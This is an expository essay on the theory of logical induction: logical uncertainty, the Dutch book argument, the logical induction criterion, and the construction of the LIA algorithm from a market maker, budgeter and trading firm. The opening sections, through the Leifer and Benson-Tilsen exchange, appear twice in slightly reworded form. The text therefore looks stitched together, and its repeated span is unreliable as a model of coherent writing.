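# How logical inductors learn to reason well

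## Uncertainty about logical facts and the rule against exploitable prices

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical and logical statements it has neither proved nor refuted, and improve those probabilities as it thinks for longer. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their founding paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet against it. Its one rule is that no betting strategy that a computer can work out quickly may win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount.

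Much of what people usually mean by reasoning well follows from this rule. The reasoner's beliefs become consistent, its probabilities match frequencies, and it picks up patterns long before it can prove them. People argue less about the proofs than about whether they explain how anything learns, which depends heavily on exactly what the rule forbids.

### A digit that nobody has computed

Nobody has computed the digit of π that is 10^100 places after the decimal point, but the definition of π determines what it is. A sensible person asked whether it is a 7 would still say the chance is about one in ten.

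*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what you already know but that you have not yet worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from other uncertainty with the example of a computer that has an input wire and an output wire and runs a program you know. You might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see. Or you might be logically uncertain, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and you have not done the calculation. You can work out the digit's parity by thinking, but not how the coin landed.

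Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that our remote digit is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1+1=2". φ must then be at least as probable as 1+1=2, which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation of φ gives φ probability 0. The theory therefore rules out the sensible answer of 10% and permits only 0 or 1, and to choose correctly the reasoner must already know whether the digit is a 7. Philosophers call this requirement to be certain of every logical truth *logical omniscience*.

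More patience would not be enough to meet it. Benson-Tilsen, discussing the theory in the comments under a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, pointed out that someone who is certain of the axioms of first-order logic, and whose probabilities respect "and" and "or", has beliefs that no program can compute. (A program that computed them for arithmetic could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and no program can do that.)

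### Weakening the Dutch book

The standard defence of the probability laws, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave in the 1920s and 1930s, makes the trouble worse. In this defence, called the *Dutch book argument*, your probability for a claim is the price at which you will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair at your own prices, that together lose you money in every logically possible situation. According to the argument, anyone open to a Dutch book is irrational, and the only way to be safe from one is to obey the laws of probability.

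Suppose you price the ticket on φ at 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, a bookie buys the ticket and you owe a dollar for something you sold for 10 cents. If the digit is not a 7, the bookie sells you the ticket, which is worthless. The digit has only one logically possible value, so in either case your loss was certain in the sense that the argument uses. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookie needs only one logical fact that you lack, so every reasoner who isn't omniscient fails the test. The statistician Leonard Savage saw how odd this is as practical advice. In a remark that opens *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper), he observed that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

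Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this difficulty back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who treated probability as the logic of degrees of belief in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) and proposed a looser standard of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities on logical sentences to be *coherent*: theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and when two sentences exclude each other, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of the two. This describes where an ideal reasoner should end up, but says little about how to reason before getting there. Hacking's 1967 paper proposed a weaker requirement for that stage, under which the law about A and B applies only once you know that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't settle what your probabilities should be before you know,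 which is the period that matters to anyone working on an open conjecture.

Some people think an answer like Hacking's is sufficient. In the discussion under Aaronson's post, the commenter Matt Leifer called logical omniscience a pseudo-problem. On his reading of the Dutch book argument, a rational agent must refuse bets that the agent *believes* are certain to lose. A mathematician who does not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can therefore rationally bet on it. Leifer accepted that, on this reading, the laws of probability bind people only as far as they believe the logical relations behind them. For example, if you think the next car round the corner cannot be both red and green, your probabilities for red and for green must add up to your probability for "red or green". If a red car with green stripes then arrives, you learn that the two colours were compatible and the probabilities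 did not have to add up this way.

Benson-Tilsen replied, following Eells, that this standard is too easy to meet. It penalises only beliefs that clash with facts the reasoner already has, so it gives no incentive to discover new ones. Someone who never works out how A, B and "A or B" are related can assign them any three numbers and still meet the standard. I think this reply succeeds against Leifer's position as a theory of *good* reasoning, though not as a theory of blame. Leifer's standard gives no way to tell a thoughtful guess about a digit of π from a silly one, though he may well be right that nobody should be called irrational for not knowing the digit.

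## Uncertainty about logical facts and the rule against exploitable prices

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical and logical statements it has neither proved nor refuted, and how those probabilities can improve as it thinks for longer. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their founding paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet against it. The paper's one rule is that no betting strategy a computer can work out quickly may win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount.

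They derive much of what people usually mean by reasoning well from this rule. The reasoner's beliefs become consistent, its probabilities match frequencies, and it picks up patterns long before it can prove them. Disagreement about the theory is less about the proofs than about whether they explain how anything learns, which depends heavily on exactly what the rule forbids.

### A digit that nobody has computed

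Nobody has computed the digit of π that is 10^100 places after the decimal point. The definition of π determines that digit, but a sensible person asked whether it is a 7 would say the chance is about one in ten.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what you already know but that you have not yet worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program that you know. You might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and you have not done the calculation. Only the second is logical uncertainty, because you can resolve it by thinking, without observing anything new.

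Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that our remote digit is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies φ. Since 1+1=2 is certain, φ must be certain too. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation of φ gives φ a probability of 0. The sensible answer of 10% is therefore wrong either way, and the reasoner must already know the digit to choose correctly between 0 and 1. Philosophers call this requirement to be certain of every logical truth *logical omniscience*.

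More patience would not be enough to meet it. Benson-Tilsen, in the comments under a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, pointed out that someone who is certain of the axioms of first-order logic, and whose probabilities respect "and" and "or", has beliefs that no program can compute. (A program that computed them for arithmetic could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and no program can do that.)

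### Weakening the Dutch book

The standard defence of the probability laws, the *Dutch book argument* of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, makes the trouble worse. In this argument, your probability for a claim is the price at which you will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair at your own prices, that together lose you money in every logically possible situation. According to the argument, anyone open to a Dutch book is irrational, and the only way to be safe from one is to obey the laws of probability.

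If you price the ticket on φ at 10 cents, a bookie who knows the digit can make you lose money. If the digit is a 7, the bookie buys the ticket for 10 cents and you owe a dollar. If it is not, the bookie sells you the worthless ticket for 10 cents. The digit has only one logically possible value, so your loss was certain in the sense that matters to the argument. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookie needs only one logical fact that you lack, so every reasoner who is not omniscient fails the test. This is odd as practical advice. To comply with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it even if the computation cost more than the prize, as Hacking (2012) points out in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, the reprint of a 1967 paper.

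Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this difficulty at least to Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), which treats probability as the logic of degrees of belief. They credit Good with proposing a looser standard of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities on logical sentences to be *coherent*: theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and when two sentences exclude each other, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of the two. Coherence describes where an ideal reasoner should end up. For a reasoner who isn't there yet, Hacking suggested relaxing the law about A and B until the implication is known. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before then, which is the period that matters to anyone working on an open conjecture.

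Some people think an answer like Hacking's is sufficient. In the discussion under Aaronson's post, the commenter Matt Leifer called logical omniscience a pseudo-problem. On his reading of the Dutch book argument, a rational agent must refuse bets that the agent *believes* will lose for certain. A mathematician who does not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true may therefore rationally bet on it. Leifer accepted the consequence that the laws of probability constrain people only as far as they believe the logical relations behind them. For example, if you think the next car round the corner cannot be both red and green, your probability that it is red or green must equal the sum of your probabilities for each color. If a red car with green stripes then arrives, you were wrong about the logic of the situation.

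Benson-Tilsen replied, following Eells, that such a standard is extremely weak. It penalises only beliefs that conflict with facts the reasoner already knows, so it gives no incentive to discover new ones. Someone who never looks into how A, B and "A or B" are logically related can assign any three numbers to them without violating the standard. Leifer may well be right that nobody deserves blame for not knowing a digit of π, but his standard gives no way to tell a thoughtful guess about the digit from a silly one.

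Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookie but limit what he can do. He must find his bets with a reasonable amount of computation, and he must be able to keep winning without end, not just once. They were partly inspired by Aaronson's 2013 argument that any account of logical uncertainty has to involve computational complexity theory.

### Prices, proofs and traders

A *market* is a computable sequence of daily price lists. On day n, the list gives every sentence φ of some formal language a rational number between 0 and 1, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$. This number is the price of a share worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and it is also the reasoner's probability for φ. One day's list might put "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. Writing beliefs down this way separates what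 the reasoner already believes from what it could find out with more effort. For example, most people already know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to find out whether the sum of a long string of ones is even.

The market runs alongside a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that releases a finite list $D_n$ of established sentences on each day n. The list grows over time, and sentences are never removed. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Another example could be a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner's task is to give high prices to sentences long before the process releases them.

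A *world* is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is *propositionally consistent* if it handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A world can be propositionally consistent even if it makes "1+1=2" false and Goldbach's conjecture true, but not if it makes both true and their conjunction false. The worlds not yet ruled out on day n are the propositionally consistent ones that make everything in $D_n$ true. Early on, many of these are impossible, because the deductive process has not yet done the work needed to show that they are.

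A *trader* is a betting strategy that each day buys and sells sentences at the market's prices. Faced with the price list above, a trader with a basic grasp of arithmetic and some doubts about Goldbach might buy 4 shares of "1+1=2", sell 3 of "1+1≠2" and sell 1 of Goldbach's conjecture, at a net cost of 2.47 dollars. Formally, the trade for day n is

$$T_n = \xi_1(\phi_1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_1)) + \dots + \xi_k(\phi_k - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_k)),$$

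where each bracket means "one share of this sentence, less what it costs today" and each ξ is the number of shares, negative for a sale. The amounts may depend on all prices up to and including today's, but they must vary continuously with them. For instance, a trader can compare φ with "not not φ" and buy as many shares of the cheaper one as the price gap in dollars, selling the same number of the dearer one. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of φ, sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ", and pockets 1 cent. The two holdings cancel in every propositionally consistent world, so the cent is free money, and the trader need have no idea what φ means.

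The continuity requirement rules out strategies that switch from buying to selling at an exact price. If such strategies were allowed, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents might have no stable price.

Finally, a trader is *efficiently computable* if it can output its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. The number of steps can therefore grow each day, but not exponentially. Garrabrant and colleagues do not consider this particular limit essential. A stricter one, such as a number of steps proportional to n², would yield "dumber" reasoners that run faster.

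### What counts as exploitation

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Let t be the day the deductive process first releases "1+1=2". Before day t, worlds in which the sentence is false are still considered possible, and in those worlds the trader loses 50 cents on each share. In the other worlds it gains 50 cents on each share. Its largest possible loss is roughly t/2 dollars, just before day t. From day t on, only worlds in which the sentence is true remain, and the trader's winnings grow by 50 cents a day without limit. A person who had to trade at the market's prices and pay out on established sentences would eventually go bankrupt.

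The general definition follows the same bookkeeping. A trader's *plausible net worth* on day n is the value of everything it has bought and sold so far, cash included, in a world still in play on that day. There are usually many such worlds and so many plausible values. Collect them over all days:

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ a propositionally consistent world that makes } D_n \text{ true} \right\}$$

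The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound and no upper bound. The lower bound keeps reckless gambling from counting as exploitation. If the trader uses the same strategy on a sentence that the deductive process never settles, again at 50 cents a day, then after n days the plausible values include both a gain and a loss of n/2 dollars. The possible loss grows without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market.

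Exploitation doesn't require that any share ever pay out, however. Take two sentences φ and ψ that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, although it proves "φ or ψ". A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Its net worth depends on the world:

| φ | ψ | Net worth of the purchase | Still in play once "φ or ψ" is out? |
|---|---|---|---|
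| true | true | +15 dollars | yes |
| true | false | +5 dollars | yes |
| false | true | +5 dollars | yes |
| false | false | −5 dollars | no |

Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the bottom row drops out and the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead in every remaining world. Nobody will ever prove either φ or ψ individually, so nobody will ever redeem a share, but the trader can still exploit the market by repeating the purchase every day if the market keeps offering these prices. The two prices are inconsistent with each other, because at least one of the sentences must be true and the pair costs only 50 cents.

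A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to the given deductive process. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*, or Garrabrant inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

The remote digit of π shows how the criterion differs from de Finetti's. If the market prices φ at 10 cents when the digit is in fact a 7, a trader with this digit written into its program can buy a share every day until the proof arrives, and profit at the market's expense. But if the price then goes to 1 dollar and stays there, the trader's profit stops growing. The criterion allows finite losses, so 10% is now a permissible answer. Leifer's agent was allowed the same answer, but a logical inductor must also avoid leaving exploitable patterns in its mistakes. If some fast program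 can exploit such a pattern forever, that program is a trader with unlimited profit, and the market fails the criterion. The later theorems all use this argument to show that a logical inductor's prices must come to reflect such patterns.

### What "on its own" means

The claim that good reasoning follows from this one rule rests on a specific set of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desiderata, properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to meet only numbers 1 and 12, then proved that it also meets numbers 2 to 11.

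| | Desideratum | What it asks of the reasoner | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can produce and refine the probabilities | Designed in |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | After unlimited thinking, beliefs obey logic and probability theory | Derived |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Claims that exclude each other get probabilities adding up to about 1 at most, before anyone settles either claim | Derived |
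| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Failing better information, a claim's probability matches how often similar claims are true | Derived |
| 5 | Calibration | Of the claims at 30%, about 30% are true | Derived |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme confidence without proof | Derived |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list has a probability above zero, even with infinitely many axioms | Derived |
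| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given unlimited time, sequence prediction is as good as that of Solomonoff's ideal but uncomputable predictor | Derived |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Derived |
| 10 | Introspection | Whoever knows something knows that she knows it | Derived |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones | Derived |
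| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Designed in |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Confidence in "for every x" approaches certainty as the examples seen approach all cases | Not met |
| 14 | Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use | Not met |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Computing effort goes to the claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
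| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers to "what if this theorem were false?" | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains credit for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

No reasoner can satisfy number 13 together with numbers 1 and 2. Nothing in the list rules out numbers 14 and 15, but the theory isn't designed to satisfy them. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it has no way of choosing what to think about next.

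It is striking that ten properties follow from one rule, and Garrabrant and colleagues take this as evidence that the rule captures part of what good reasoning is. They compare it to the support that ordinary probability theory gets from the many good properties that follow from the ban on Dutch books. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number ten suggests, because several of the properties overlap (numbers 6 and 7 clearly do). The theorems also establish formal versions of desiderata that began as loose intuitions, and some hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, lists only the first twelve desiderata, so a reader who starts there will see a theory that meets every desideratum listed.

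The reasoner learns "on its own" only in a limited sense, because all its information about what is true comes from the deductive process. LIA, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, could start from nothing but reports like "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true" and "sentence 8517 is false", with no account of what the numbered sentences mean. If it is attached to a theorem prover for arithmetic, it develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic, and the same holds for set theory. The algorithm needs no built-in knowledge of arithmetic, but someone has to supply it with a reliable stream of theorems, and every guarantee is relative to that stream.

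Under this rule, the standard of good reasoning depends on the class of traders, because a mistake matters only if one of them can exploit it. A market that each day puts 10% on "the nth digit of π is a 7" is safe only if no efficiently computable trader can predict the digits well enough to profit. Traders with more computing time might be able to exploit the same prices.

The definition values a trader's holdings only in worlds that respect "and", "or" and "not", so this part of logic is built in before any learning happens. This is why the arbitrage between φ and "not not φ" made money at once, without waiting for a theorem. The logic of "for every" and "there exists" is not built in, so the deductive process has to release its axioms along with everything else. A trader can also count as an exploiter by buying cheap shares in a sentence that the process never refutes. If the price sinks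 toward zero, the trader can spend at most 1 dollar in total while its stock of shares grows without limit. The sentence is still true in some world that the process has not ruled out, and the value of the shares in such worlds also grows without limit.

This accounting also does not discount profits for delay. A profit that arrives after a billion days counts as much as one that arrives tomorrow, and a trader may carry any fixed loss for any length of time before it starts to make money.

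## How the algorithm finds prices that no trader can exploit

The criterion is worth studying only if some market can meet it. It isn't obvious that one can, because there are infinitely many efficiently computable traders, and each can base its trades on that day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can meet the criterion by constructing one, LIA, from three routines. The *market maker* sets prices in response to a single trading strategy, the *budgeter* limits what a trader can lose, and the *trading firm* combines all efficiently computable traders into that single strategy.

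### Setting prices against one trader

In the simplest case, there is one trader and one sentence φ. The trader's strategy for the day is a formula that gives the number of shares it will buy at each possible price. The market maker reads this formula before setting the price, so it can look for a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. If the trader demands 0.9 − p shares at price p, that price is 90 cents. If the trader buys at every price, no such price exists, but the market maker can charge 1 dollar, the most a share can pay. If the trader sells at every price, the market maker can set the price at 0. In each case the trader gains nothing from the day's trade, whether φ is true or false.

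This works because trades vary continuously with prices, so a demand that is positive at some prices and negative at others must be zero somewhere in between. By contrast, a trader that buys one share of φ below 50 cents and sells one share at 50 cents or above jumps from buying to selling. Whatever the price, this trader makes at least 50 cents in some world. For example, at 49 cents it gains 51 cents if φ is true, and at 50 cents it gains 50 cents if φ is false.

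With several sentences, the demand for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the market maker can't settle them one at a time. It has to treat the prices of all the sentences in the strategy as one point 𝕍 in a cube, with one dimension per sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that moves this point:

$$\text{fix}(\mathbb{V})(\phi) = \max\Big(0,\ \min\big(1,\ \mathbb{V}(\phi) + T_n(\mathbb{P}_{\le n-1}, \mathbb{V})[\phi]\big)\Big)$$

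The last term is the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at prices 𝕍, given the price history. The map raises the price of whatever the trader would buy, lowers the price of whatever it would sell, and keeps every price between 0 and 1. The map is only a device for finding the right prices, so adding a number of shares to a price need not make economic sense. *Brouwer's fixed point theorem* states that every continuous map from a cube into itself has at least one fixed point, which is a point the map leaves unchanged. This map is continuous because the trades are, so it has a fixed point.

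At a fixed point, each sentence is in one of three situations. The trader leaves it alone, or buys it at a price of exactly 1, or sells it at a price of exactly 0. The trader's gain in a world 𝕎 is therefore

$$\mathbb{W}(T_n) = \sum_{\phi} T_n[\phi]\,\big(\mathbb{W}(\phi) - \mathbb{V}(\phi)\big) \le 0,$$

because no term in the sum can be positive.

### Finding the prices by brute force

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that these prices exist but gives no method for finding them. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, explains the map as pushing prices up or down, but the prices may never settle if the push is repeated. For example, with the trader that trades φ against "not not φ", the map turns prices of 40 and 50 cents into 50 and 40, then back again, forever, even though any pair of equal prices is a fixed point.

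The market maker instead tries one list of rational prices after another. A fixed point may be irrational, so it accepts the first list that comes close enough, in the sense that

$$\mathbb{W}\big(T_n(\mathbb{P}_{\le n-1}, \mathbb{P}_n)\big) \le 2^{-n} \quad \text{for every world } \mathbb{W}.$$

Although there are infinitely many worlds, only the truth values of the traded sentences matter, so k sentences give at most 2^k cases to check. The market maker can compute each case exactly, because strategies may use only prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maximums and a form of division that never divides by less than 1. The search is guaranteed to end because the trader's gains vary continuously, so all prices near enough to a fixed point pass the test, and some of those are rational.

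The trader can gain at most half a dollar on day 1, a quarter on day 2, an eighth on day 3, and so on. Its total gain therefore always stays below 1 dollar, even in worlds that the deductive process has already ruled out. The market maker does not use the deductive process.

### Two traders who disagree

Suppose that trader 1 demands 0.5(0.9 − p) shares of φ and trader 2 demands 0.25(0.3 − p). The market maker treats them as one strategy with the combined demand

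$$0.5(0.9 - p) + 0.25(0.3 - p) = 0.525 - 0.75p,$$

which is zero at p = 0.7. Trader 1 thinks φ is cheap at 70 cents and buys a tenth of a share, and trader 2 sells a tenth of a share.

| | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of φ at 70 cents | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Result if φ is proved | +3 cents | −3 cents | 0 |
| Result if φ is refuted | −7 cents | +7 cents | 0 |

The price is a weighted average of 90 and 30 cents. Trader 1 gets twice the weight because it trades twice as many shares for each cent of disagreement.

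The brute-force search may return a cruder price. Suppose it tries 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on, by increasing denominator. At 50 cents the two traders together would buy 0.15 shares and gain 7.5 cents if φ is true. The tolerance on day 3 is 12.5 cents, so the search accepts that price. On day 4 the tolerance is half as large, so the search continues to 2/3. On day 7 it rejects 2/3 and reaches 5/7, or about 71 cents.

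The market maker only ensures that the two traders gain almost nothing *together*. If a similar sentence comes up every day and the deductive process always proves it, trader 1 makes 3 cents a day forever, at trader 2's expense. Their combined gain stays at zero, but trader 1 exploits the market. To prevent this, the construction has to stop trader 2 from losing money indefinitely.

### Capping losses

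The budgeter takes a trader T and a budget of b dollars, and produces a trader $B^b$ that never falls below −b in any world still in play. On day n it trades

$$B^b_n = T_n \cdot \inf_{\mathbb{W}} \left[\max\left(1,\ \frac{-\mathbb{W}(T_n)}{b + \mathbb{W}\big(\sum_{i \le n-1} T_i\big)}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

where 𝕎 ranges over the worlds that the deductive process has not ruled out by day n. The numerator is what today's trade would lose in that world. The denominator is what the trader has left there, which is its starting budget plus or minus everything it has gained or lost so far. If the trader can afford the trade in every world, the factor is 1 and the trade goes through unchanged. If in some world the trade would lose twice what the trader has left, the budgeter halves it.

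A second rule overrides this formula. If the original trader's net worth has ever been −b or lower, in a world that was in play on that day, the budgeted version trades nothing from then on. A trade that needs trimming would have taken the original trader below −b, so the second rule applies the next day. A budgeted trader therefore copies the original exactly, has at most one trade trimmed, and then stops for good. The budgeter preserves possible wins only when the budget is large enough, although Fletcher describes it as limiting losses without affecting possible wins. If the original would have been down 1.10 dollars before making a fortune, its 1-dollar version misses the fortune.

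Possible losses on unsettled bets count against a trader's budget. Suppose a trader buys 0.2 shares of φ at 70 cents every day while φ remains open. After seven days it is down 98 cents in the worlds where φ is false, even though no evidence against φ has appeared. A version with a 1-dollar budget can then lose only 2 more cents, and by day 9 it has stopped trading. If the deductive process proves φ on day 20, the proof comes too late to help that version.

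Of the three routines, only the budgeter uses the deductive process. Theorems affect LIA's prices only by changing which worlds the budgeter considers when it checks a trader's losses, apart from anything individual traders compute themselves.

### Adding up all the traders

The trading firm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but there is no general way to tell whether an arbitrary program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues get around this by listing pairs of a program and a polynomial. For the kth pair, the firm runs the program on day n for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the firm uses it. Otherwise, trader k makes no trades that day. Every trader on the list is therefore efficient, and every efficiently computable trader appears on it at least once.

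Trader k also trades nothing before day k, so the firm handles only n traders on day n. Write $S^k$ for trader k with this late start. The firm's strategy is

$$\text{TradingFirm}_n = \sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b} \cdot \text{Budgeter}_n\big(b,\ S^k_{\le n},\ \mathbb{P}_{\le n-1}\big).$$

The firm includes each trader in the sum once for every budget of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on, because it can't determine in advance how much a successful trader will lose before it starts to win. The weight halves with each extra dollar of budget. Summed over all budgets, trader 1's weight is 1/2, trader 2's is 1/4, and trader 3's is 1/8. The demands 0.5(0.9 − p) and 0.25(0.3 − p) in the example are what the first two traders contribute if they demand 0.9 − p and 0.3 − p shares and no budget has run out.

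The firm can compute the infinite sum over budgets because a trader's total trading by day $n$ is limited, so its losses must be below some number $C_n$. For budgets above $C_n$, the budgeter leaves the trader's strategy unchanged, so those terms add up to that strategy with weight $2^{-k-C_n}$.

The weights also limit what the firm can lose. A version with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the firm's total loss in any world still in play is at most

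$$\sum_{k} \sum_{b} 2^{-k-b} \cdot b = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

### LIA and why no trader exploits it

LIA alternates between the firm and the market maker. On day n the firm reads the past prices and writes down its strategy, and the market maker then finds prices for that strategy:

$$\text{LIA}_n = \text{MarketMaker}_n\big(\text{TradingFirm}_n(\text{LIA}_{\le n-1}),\ \text{LIA}_{\le n-1}\big).$$

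The algorithm gives a price of 0 to any sentence the firm does not trade that day, so the reasoner's explicit beliefs form a finite list.

To prove that LIA satisfies the criterion, suppose an efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Let k be its number on the firm's list. It misses the first k − 1 days, but this changes its net worth by only a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market. Its losses are bounded, so some whole number b is larger than anything it ever loses. The budgeter never changes the trades of the version with budget b, so that version makes unlimited money. The firm holds this version with weight $2^{-k-b}$ and loses at most 2 dollars in total on all the others, so the firm makes unlimited money too. This is a contradiction, because the market maker keeps the firm's gains below 1 dollar.

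The same steps give an explicit ceiling. In every world still in play,

$$2^{-k-b} \cdot (\text{gains of trader } k \text{ with budget } b) - 2 < 1,$$

so trader k with budget b can never gain more than $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For trader 20 with a 5-dollar budget this comes to about 100 million dollars, so a trader's place on the list matters a great deal at finite times.

### Successful traders do not gain weight

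Markets usually shift influence toward the people who have been right, because they end up with more money to bet. LIA does this only to a limited extent. The budgeter tracks each trader's accumulated wealth in every world, but uses this only to cap losses. For example, a trader with a 1-dollar budget that has won 10 dollars in every world may now lose up to 11 dollars. The budgeter never increases a trade, and the weights $2^{-k-b}$ stay fixed.

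Prices still move toward those the successful traders favor, because the unsuccessful traders stop trading. Suppose that traders 1 and 2 bet on a new sentence every day, that the price is 70 cents at first, and that the deductive process proves each sentence by the next day. At full size, trader 2 sells 0.4 shares a day and loses 12 cents. Its 1-dollar version stops after nine days of trading, which cuts trader 2's total weight from 1/4 to 1/8, while trader 1's weight stays at 1/2. The price rises to 78 cents, then to 83 cents when the 2-dollar version stops and 86 cents when the 3-dollar version stops, and it keeps approaching 90 cents as larger versions stop. It goes above 90 cents only if some other trader buys at a higher price.

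A trader can raise its stakes as it wins if its program is written to do so. The firm's list includes such programs, each with a fixed weight, so any compounding of wealth comes from individual traders' strategies, not from how LIA combines the traders.

### Every logical inductor as a market

LIA sets its prices by simulating traders, but other logical inductors might not. A converse to the construction shows that the prices of any logical inductor are still prices at which some market of traders with finite budgets would clear.

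A mirror trader can take the opposite side of every trade that a budgeted trader makes at a logical inductor's prices, so that total demand is zero and the market clears. The mirror trader loses whatever the first trader gains. The first trader's losses are bounded and it cannot exploit the prices, so its gains must be bounded too. A finite budget can therefore cover the mirror trader's losses. If the first trader could exploit the prices, the mirror trader would go bankrupt on any finite budget.

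Extending this to all efficiently computable traders may require smaller weights than LIA's. Each trader's gains have a ceiling, but the ceilings might grow from one trader to the next faster than LIA's weights shrink, and then the combined gains could be unlimited. Dividing each trader's LIA weight by one plus its ceiling, for example, keeps the combined gains finite, so a single mirror trader can cover them. This proves that a suitable market exists, although there may be no way to compute the weights.

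The converse shows that every logical inductor can be represented as a market, but it doesn't explain much about how any particular one works. The mirror trader cancels the other traders' demands at every price, so the logical inductor's prices are only one of many sets that would clear this market. The mirror trader could single them out by also buying a sentence whenever its price is below the logical inductor's price and selling whenever it is above, but then somebody would have to write those prices into the mirror trader beforehand. If a mathematician's beliefs satisfied the criterion, they would have a market representation too, but this would not mean that her brain contains anything like traders.

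### Defensive forecasting

The market maker has a precursor in *Defensive Forecasting*, where Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe a three-player game about predicting ordinary events. In each round, Skeptic announces a betting strategy $S_n$, Forecaster announces a probability $p_n$, and Reality reveals whether the outcome $y_n$ is 0 or 1. Skeptic's capital changes by $S_n(p_n)(y_n - p_n)$. If the strategy is continuous, Forecaster can keep this capital from growing by picking a probability at which $S_n$ is zero, or by picking 1 if $S_n$ is always positive and 0 if it is always negative. The market maker uses the same rule for a single sentence, but with a small tolerance. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, extend the method to predictions with many dimensions, using a more general relative of Brouwer's theorem. *Predictions as statements and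 decisions* connects the idea to an older lemma by Leonid Levin, which yields ideal forecasts for any given test of randomness.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their method to work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), who used prediction markets to design a learning algorithm that bets on events.

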